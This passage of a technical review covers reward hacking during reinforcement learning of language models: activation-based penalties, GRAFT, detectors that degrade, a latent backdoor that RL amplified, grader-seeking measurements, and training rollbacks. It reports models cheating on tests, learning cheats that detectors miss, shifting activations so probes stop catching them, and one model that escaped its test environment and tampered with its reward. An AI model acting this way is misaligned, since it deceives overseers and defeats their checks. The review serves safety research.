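Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the shortcut sentence and the proper one. A new text's score is the dot product of its activations with d. In all 20 remaining pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher than the proper one.

The shortcut score also distinguished cheating from honest rollouts on coding tasks, where a randomly chosen cheating rollout outscored a randomly chosen honest one 97 percent of the time. For similar scores measuring verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was 51 to 57 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Scores for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut score did.

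### How the score lowers the advantage

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, compares each rollout's score s with the scores of the other rollouts in its group:

z = (s − s̄) / max(sd, 0.1)

Here s̄ and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The minimum of 0.1 keeps the division from enlarging tiny differences, as GRPO's normalization did with the prediction bonus in ALFWorld. Rollouts with a positive z then lose reward in one of two ways:

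additive: r′ = r − α · z

multiplicative: r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

σ is the sigmoid function, and the main experiments used α = 2. GRPO computes the advantages from the new rewards r′, so the group's mean already includes the penalties.

The paper describes the activations as coming from the prompt's last token. Those would be the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the score presumably uses activations from a later position.

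In the experiments, code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. Suppose a group has two cheating rollouts, one honest solution and one honest failure, and the cheating rollouts have higher shortcut scores than the other two. The table shows each rollout's advantage.

| Rollout | Reward | z | No penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cheat | 3.5 | +1 | +0.58 | −0.23 | −0.86 |
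| Honest solution | 3.5 | −1 | +0.58 | +1.61 | +1.58 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1 | −1.73 | −1.15 | +0.15 |

Both penalties separate the honest solution from the cheats. The multiplicative version also gives the honest failure a small positive advantage, because the cheats' negative rewards lower the mean reward.

Only rollouts with above-average shortcut scores lose reward, because a two-sided rule would also reward low scores. The model could then increase its reward by lowering its score further, without solving anything. The one-sided rule removes that bonus, but normalization still compares the rollouts with each other. If all four rollouts in the example were cheats and their z values were unchanged, their advantages would be zero without a penalty. With either penalty, the two with lower scores would get +1 and the other two −1, so training would reinforce the less conspicuous cheats.

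With α = 2, the multiplicative rule also takes away the entire reward of an honest solution whose score is barely above average. For any positive z, σ(z) is above 0.5, so the reward is multiplied by a number between 0 and −1. With α = 1, the multiplier is between 0.5 and 0, and a cheating solution keeps part of its reward. This probably explains why one model's cheating rate fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2, then changed little at higher values.

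### Cheating and solving rates

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems. They measured how often the models cheated on test problems where the exploit still worked, and how often they correctly solved test problems where it did not. Each cell gives the cheating rate, then the solving rate.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
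|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction while generating rollouts | 72.3% / 6.1% | 53.4% / 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| No exploit available in training | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

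The multiplicative penalty recovered most of the solving ability lost to cheating. It also reduced cheating in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 79.0 to 18.1 percent and raised solving from 11.5 to 20.1 percent. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, cheating fell from 75.2 to 16.0 percent and solving rose from 14.0 to 24.5 percent. The judge, given a general prompt that did not describe the exploit, came fairly close to the same reduction in cheating, so reading activations may matter less than the form and strength of the penalty.

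When training offered no exploit, the multiplicative penalty hardly affected Phi-4-mini, which solved 15.0 percent of the problems with it and 15.2 percent without it. This is surprising, because the penalty removes the reward from every rollout with an above-average shortcut score, whether or not the rollout cheated. If the shortcut score had little to do with correctness in those runs, the lost rewards may have averaged out as noise.

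### Cheating when honest rewards are scarce

Without an intervention, both models often tried to cheat in about the first ten steps and failed. They then attempted honest solutions until around step 25, rarely succeeded, and went back to cheating, this time successfully. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds.

Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, successful cheating began earlier. Discarding honest successes can therefore speed up reward hacking, because it leaves fewer honest solutions to compete with the exploit. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini continued to solve the problems honestly, but the Llama model still returned to cheating.

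In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs on a set of hard problems, of which it could initially solve 20 percent. It learned to cheat in six of ten runs on an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49 percent. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference.

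### Countdown-Code

The models in these experiments discovered the exploit during reinforcement learning, but a model can also learn to cheat before then. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced cheating to the earlier stage of training in which a model imitates examples.

Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returns a solution file and a test file, and gets a proxy reward of 1 if the solution passes the test. Because the model can edit both files, it can also pass by changing the test or the problem. The researchers separately check each answer against the original puzzle, so they know the true success rate.

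They first trained models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the returned test and about 1.2 percent of which were cheats. Without this stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. With it, several of the others did too, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating in over 96 percent of its answers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero.

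Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in the sets of 2,000 answers that models were trained to imitate. In three small models, cheating began later and rose more slowly when 5 percent of the answers were cheats than when 10 or 20 percent were.

They then compared several interventions on the Qwen2.5 model.

| Intervention | Cheating rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 96% | fell as cheating spread |
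| Mild instruction not to cheat | below 20% | about 40% |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | below 20% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | almost none without the instruction | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Reward penalty | below 20% | kept improving |
| Removing cheats from the imitation data | near 0% | about 78% |

Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to use the exploit during training and removing the instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to cheat only when instructed. Here the model cheated nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it, but it learned less about solving the puzzle than it did with the penalty.

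Removing examples of cheating from the imitation data gave the best result on both measures. This requires checking a fixed dataset once, and reinforcement learning then runs without a detector. But it would not have prevented cheating in the two models that learned to cheat without seeing any examples, or in the models in Wu and Tang's experiments.

### What a reward penalty does in a group

Khalifa and colleagues gave honest solutions a reward of 1, cheats a reward of 1 − p and failures a reward of 0, with the penalty p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25 more than a failure.

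Standard GRPO can cancel such a penalty. In a group of eight with one cheat and seven failures, dividing by the standard deviation gives the cheat an advantage of 2.65 for every value of p below 1. The penalty starts to matter when the group also contains an honest solution. Even then, it discourages cheating only if it lowers the cheat's reward below the group's average. Partial penalties therefore work best once the model can solve some of the problems, as this model could.

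The penalties also reduced cheating outside the puzzle. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of cheats among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 38 to 15 percent as the penalty increased. On a set of LeetCode problems, it fell from 14 to 3 percent.

Countdown-Code is a favorable setting for penalties because the model can cheat only by editing something it should leave alone, so comparing the files before and after its attempt reveals every cheat.

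### A detector with a blind spot

Training against an incomplete detector can favor the exploits it misses. In the earlier three-action model of failing, honest work and cheating, suppose there are two kinds of cheating that earn the same reward. Without a detector, the more common kind stays more common. If a detector recognizes only one kind and cuts its reward to 0, this can delay cheating, but the other kind becomes the only behavior with the maximum reward. By the result of Barzdukas and colleagues, its probability then approaches 1, even if it was less common at first.

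In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Countdown-Code puzzle with a detector that caught every cheat of one kind and none of the others. A reward penalty eliminated the detected kind, but the model learned another and used it in about 26 percent of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the proxy reward and the detector's output might have concluded that the model was not cheating.

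Dropping the flagged rollouts had the same weakness when Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks, using detectors that missed some kinds of cheating. Whether they penalized or dropped flagged rollouts, the model still cheated, almost exclusively in ways the detector missed.

### GRAFT: confining the update to removable parameters

Their own method, GRAFT, leaves the rewards unchanged and uses the detector to decide which parameters a rollout may change. It freezes the original parameters and adds two sets of neurons, called RETAIN and FORGET, to every layer of the model. After training, developers keep RETAIN and remove FORGET before they use the model.

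Each training step works as follows.

1. The model generates rollouts with both sets active, and the detector flags some of them.
2. Unflagged rollouts update both sets.
3. Flagged rollouts update only FORGET, with twice the usual strength.
4. A small number of additional rollouts, from tasks without the exploit, train the model with RETAIN alone.

The doubling makes up for the missing update to RETAIN. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheats less than unflagged ones, so the detector would act as a weak penalty.

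GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's mean. The earlier group had four rewards of 1, three of 0 and one of 10 from an exploit. If the detector flags the exploit, the mean falls from 1.75 to 0.57, and the normalized advantage of the honest passes rises from −0.24 to +0.14. Their advantage is still small because the standard deviation includes the exploit.

Adam's scaling would normally enlarge RETAIN's steps to make up for the masked rollouts and shrink FORGET's steps to cancel the doubling. To prevent this, GRAFT computes Adam's running average of squared gradients as if there were no masking or doubling.

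In the puzzle experiment, the complete model used the detected cheat in up to 38 percent of its answers. After Ward and colleagues removed the FORGET parameters, the model cheated in 1.6 percent of its answers, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. In a version of the puzzle that rules out cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A control model had both parameter sets trained on every rollout before one was removed. It solved about as many puzzles but cheated in roughly 22 percent of its answers, so the low cheating rate came from separating the updates, not from deleting parameters.

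### Why undetected cheats stayed rare

Undetected cheats still update RETAIN, so it is not obvious why removing FORGET also removes them. In the puzzle, undetected cheats barely appeared during training. The detected cheat was more common at first and kept its full reward, which was the same as the reward for an undetected cheat. It soon spread, and other cheats could not earn more than the model was already getting.

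This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model sampled undetected cheats throughout training in some of the toy tasks. Ward and colleagues suggest that what FORGET learns from detected cheats may also make undetected ones likely. Each undetected cheat would then produce a smaller update, or more of its update would go to FORGET. They say their evidence for both ideas is limited.

The researchers also tested GRAFT on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate recorded work on programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheats, and the researchers labeled a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent. Without that prompt, most methods had cheating rates below about 5 percent, so the comparison was less informative. Each method had only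 one training run.

### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT depends on FORGET learning something general about cheating. In one toy task, swapping which kinds of cheat the detector recognized left the final model cheating about 60 percent of the time. GRAFT can also lose useful skills, because honest rollouts update both sets of parameters, and removing FORGET also removes some of what the model learns from them.

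Since GRAFT does not lower the reward for cheating, the model may stop producing honest attempts, leaving RETAIN with none to learn from. This happened in a variant of a sorting task, where a reward penalty gave slightly better task performance.

In the toy tasks, GRAFT produced less cheating than penalties at every detector catch rate, from 100 percent of the recognizable cheats down to 10 percent, but it often did worse on the task itself. In a version of the puzzle where only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures.

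The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single answer, and simple rule-based detectors. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where penalties were known to produce undetected cheating, so the results do not measure how common that problem is. A language-model judge's errors are less regular than those of these rules, and GRAFT has not yet been tested with such a judge in reinforcement learning.

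### Detectors that lose accuracy during training

Wong and colleagues used more realistic detectors, including language-model judges and probes, which are small networks that read the model's activations. They compared these with simulated detectors, which gave the correct verdict except for random errors 10 or 30 percent of the time. The simulated detectors suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

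A calculation with their reward values shows why random detector errors do less harm than systematic ones. A successful cheat earned 3.5, and a flagged rollout lost 3. If the detector catches 90 percent of cheats, a cheat is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time and draws a false alarm 10 percent of the time is worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honest work earns more reward on average. Random errors keep the catch rate at 90 percent however the model cheats. But if the errors follow a pattern, training can reinforce the kinds of cheats the detector misses. If the catch rate fell to 50 percent, a cheat would be worth 2.0, more than the honest attempt.

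The judges' errors followed patterns. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges that were not used in training lost 30 to 34 percent of their accuracy on the same model's answers. Adding a second judge may therefore help less than expected, even if it was trained independently. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all had performed similarly before the model was trained.

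Probes failed differently: the model first learned cheats that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe recognized even fewer. Dropping flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them prevented the shift but not the cheating. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but 40 percent of runs with the strongest graded penalty ended up producing only wrong answers.

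Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, had more success with a detector that reads activations. Before reinforcement learning, they prepared the detector using examples of cheating and honest work that another model had written for the same kind of task, and then kept it fixed. During training, they lowered the reward for flagged tokens and withheld the test reward from heavily flagged answers. A 20-billion-parameter model almost never cheated over 720 steps with three random seeds, and it solved more held-out problems honestly than when trained without the detector. A simpler probe worked about as well.

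The difference may come from the training examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their detector on the exploits that the task allowed, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues instead trained a probe on cheats from three earlier runs, it suppressed cheating in new runs too, although activations still shifted away from the patterns it detected.

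How the detector's score enters training also affects whether the detector keeps working. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the score directly to the training objective, so the gradient passed through the detector and changed the activations it read. By step 720, the detector no longer flagged known cheats. When they instead used the score to lower rewards, it still flagged nearly all of them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports that passing gradients through a probe suppressed cheating but badly degraded the probe, and that refitting the probe restored detection.

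Advantage Modification uses its score only to change rewards, so it avoids the more damaging route. Wu and Tang also found that the shortcut direction barely changed during reinforcement learning. But the models in that comparison had trained without the penalty, so the result does not show whether the direction stays reliable when training rewards low scores. The two models trained with the multiplicative penalty still cheated in 15 and 25 percent of their answers, and the paper does not report whether they had learned to cheat in ways that avoid a high score.

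## Whole training runs: how small updates add up

A cheat that the detector misses keeps its reward in every batch, so how common it becomes depends on how long training lasts. Suppose a behavior starts in 1 percent of rollouts, and a limit on updates allows its probability to grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per batch. If it grows that fast, its probability after n batches is 0.01 · 1.2ⁿ, which passes 99 percent at the 26th batch. In general,

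n = ln( final probability / initial probability ) / ln( growth factor )

| Growth per batch | Batches from 1% to 99% | Batches from 0.01% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26 | 51 |
| 1.05 | 95 | 189 |
| 1.01 | 462 | 925 |

Growth usually slows as a behavior becomes dominant. If each batch multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by 1.2 instead of the probability, the rise from 1 to 99 percent takes 51 batches.

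A limit on each update caps how fast the policy can change, so halving a small limit roughly doubles the time a rewarded exploit takes to become common. The limit keeps the exploit rare only if training ends before then, or if something else stops the exploit from earning more reward than other behavior.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, measured how a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, grew from an even lower starting rate. Poisoned training examples taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call a tool that the attacker controlled. After this imitation stage, the attack succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time. But the tool could return correct answers every time, so calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 40–98 percent on inputs like those in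 training and 13–30 percent on held-out ones.

An attacker planted the behavior without changing the data, rewards or algorithm used in reinforcement learning. The behavior spread because it earned more reward, and an accidental exploit can also earn more reward.

### Growth inside the clipping range

An exploit can also grow too slowly for the ratio clip to notice. In the earlier model of a policy with one logit, an exploit with a lead of 1 went from 5 to 95 percent in about 500 updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, each expected update multiplies the exploit's probability p by about

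1 + 0.1 · p · (1 − p)²

This factor is at most 1.015, which it reaches when p is one third. Eight such steps on the same batch would bring the ratio to about 1.12. If the updates follow the expected gradient, the exploit takes over without PPO's threshold of 1.2 ever masking a sample.

Language-model training can also stay mostly inside the range, as it did in the random-reward runs by Chen and colleagues.

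Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, developed a theory of how a policy narrows under these conditions. They start from the effect that training on one rollout has on another. If Uᵢ is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability, an update on rollout j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η changes that log-probability by about

η · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

When the dot product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, reinforcing one rollout also reinforces the other. The researchers define a strategy as a group of rollouts that reinforce each other and interact in nearly the same way with all other rollouts. To compare this definition with ordinary solution methods, they had a language model label correct answers to MATH-500 problems by method. Answers that used the same method reinforced each other far more than answers that used different methods.

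Their main theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes that the old policy in the probability ratio is replaced at every step, and that the learning rate is far smaller than the clipping range. The ratio then compares two policies that are one small step apart, so it stays close to 1 and clipping removes almost nothing. The theorem also requires answers to be long, within bounds set by the learning rate, and accuracy to stay strictly between 0 and 100 percent. Under these conditions, the policy very likely ends up putting nearly all its probability for a given problem on one strategy. This takes far fewer steps than there are tokens in an answer.

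A second theorem shows that reaching any given accuracy on a varied set of problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Training that keeps narrowing the policy must eventually fall below that minimum, which would explain why accuracy can collapse after a long period of improvement. In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO collapsed on the AIME 2026 competition. GRPO also collapsed with a KL penalty and with a related penalty. Neither penalty can preserve several strategies if one earns enough more reward than the others.

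These runs lost accuracy instead of gaining reward from an exploit, and the surviving strategy could be honest. But if the surviving strategy were an exploit, the honest methods would disappear in the same way, without any unusually large update.

The researchers' remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and adds a term that keeps any one from outgrowing the others. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over other methods. It might also preserve honest methods that an exploit would otherwise replace. But the balancing term works on answers the grader marks correct, so it could equally preserve an exploit that fools the grader.

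### Which traits training selects

Some habits help with many kinds of problems, unlike a solution method, which helps with only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the "training pressures" behind these changes, so researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The team, which also includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework across several training setups and models. They aim to find which pressures make harmful traits more common and to change those pressures instead of treating the symptoms.

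The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments (types of training task, each with its own scoring rule). One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will earn reward and acts on that.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simpler model, suggests how variety could have this effect. It divides rollouts into reward-seeking ones, with probability p, and all others. The expected reward in one environment is

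p · s + (1 − p) · l

where s is the average reward of the reward-seeking rollouts and l, the local skill, is the average reward of the others. Gradient ascent on this formula changes the logit for reward-seeking in proportion to p · (1 − p) · (s − l). As with the cheat in the three-action model, a small p makes the push small. But here both skills also improve with practice, so reward-seeking has to spread before the local skill catches up.

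Training on a variety of environments can bring this race close to a different result. In a numerical example, reward-seeking always succeeds, the local skill starts at 50 percent, and 1 percent of rollouts are initially reward-seeking. With only one environment and the same learning rate for both logits, reward-seeking has risen to just 1.06 percent by the time the local skill reaches 99 percent.

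Now suppose there are 100 such environments, and reward-seeking learned in one transfers fully to the others, while local skills do not transfer at all. Reward-seeking then gets a hundred updates for each update to any one local skill, and it passes 95 percent before the local skills reach 70 percent. Holding the total amount of training fixed does not change this result, because each local skill gets only a hundredth of the updates while reward-seeking still benefits from all of them.

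In the post's simulations, reward-seeking that was rarer at the start needed more environments before it took over. The relation was roughly linear on a log-log plot. The same general pattern held when the environments varied in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

The model's conclusion depends mostly on those two conditions, and nobody has measured whether they hold in large training runs. The model also represents reward-seeking as a single number, assumes that getting better at a task does not help a reward-seeker, and adds up transfer between environments linearly. Its argument applies to any broadly useful habit, including harmless ones such as careful arithmetic.

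The race suggests that a limit could do more than delay reward-seeking if it slows rare behaviors more than common ones, because the local skills then have time to catch up. A limit that slows everything equally leaves the outcome unchanged, since only the relative speeds matter. If a limit slowed reward-seeking fifteenfold in the example with 100 environments and did not affect local skills, reward-seeking would still be below 2 percent when the local skills reached 99 percent. This works only if honest work can eventually get about as much reward as cheating. On problems that the model can pass only by cheating, cheating keeps its reward advantage.

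### Siding with the grader

A model that cares about its grader and one that cares about its users behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the automated grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both sets of documents describe only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

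Both copies then write code, and R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. The measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions) − logit R(grader prefers loops)

where logit R = ln( R/(1 − R) ). A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The logit keeps the measure comparable between features that are already common and features that are rare.

The preliminary tests described only one party's preference, which a model could follow in order to please someone else. For example, models trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a convention required by an invented EU law because they inferred that the leadership would want to comply. The tests now describe two parties with opposing preferences, so a shift toward the grader's choice can't be mistaken for an attempt to please the users.

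The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained each version to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap consistently favored the party each version had learned to please.

They then applied the method to checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, tended to grow during training. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the checkpoints were not simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

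In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The invented documents described either a grader that rewards completing tasks and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
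| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw the documents. The documents therefore did not make it less honest, but its honesty came to depend heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty and promises in general, so they compare the two conditions with each other rather than with the starting level.

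The comparison shows that the trait grew over one run, but not which part of the training caused the growth. The checkpoints also lacked a released model's safety training, and unforeseen differences between the two sets of documents could have influenced the results. A separate comparison links the trait more closely to reward hacking. Sensitivity to the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

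Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment with many exploits at once. The company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take harmful actions for them. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

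This fits the idea that varied training can turn separate exploits into a general habit. But testing it would require varying the number of environments while keeping the amount of cheating the same.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes what a model has learned since then, which limits on single updates do not do. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty, by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

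Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated both behaviors and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again. Changing the environments matters as much as going back to the earlier checkpoint. If an exploit becomes 1.2 times as common with each batch, going back ten batches cuts its frequency to about a sixth, but another ten batches with the same rewards would bring it back.

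Fixing the reward without returning to an earlier checkpoint can also fail. In the ALFWorld experiments, removing the faulty normalization did not restore an agent that had already collapsed, because almost all its rollouts failed and the rewards contained almost no useful information.

### Finding the exploit in time

A rollback requires someone to notice the problem while a clean checkpoint still exists. If reviewers read 100 random rollouts from each batch, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 1 percent of rollouts, but only a 10 percent chance if it occurs in 0.1 percent. Reducing the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.05 would mean the behavior takes 81 batches, rather than 22, to rise from 1 to 50 percent. A tighter limit on updates can therefore make monitoring more effective, even though it does not stop the exploit.

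Reviewers also have to recognize what they see. In Zhang's backdoor experiments, language models searched for the planted behavior, but even after repeated improvements to their prompts, about 21 of every 22 flags were false alarms (a precision of 4.5 percent).

Training statistics can give a warning without anyone reading the rollouts. Huang, Xu and Li propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index, which measures how similarly the answers in a group push the policy. If vᵢ is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits, the index is

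‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²

The index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level in models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early and rose sharply before accuracy collapsed. An early alarm leaves time to act but gives little indication of when the collapse will come. The index also cannot distinguish a policy settling on an exploit from one settling on a good method.

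Anthropic detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards only late in training, and has monitored its training for undesirable behavior since that model. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During that time it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after repairs.

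Some faults still got through because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic later assessed incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems. It wrote that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

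Automatic pauses can shorten the time between a warning and a response. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system triggers a pause. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. In August, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from them. It designed the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it.
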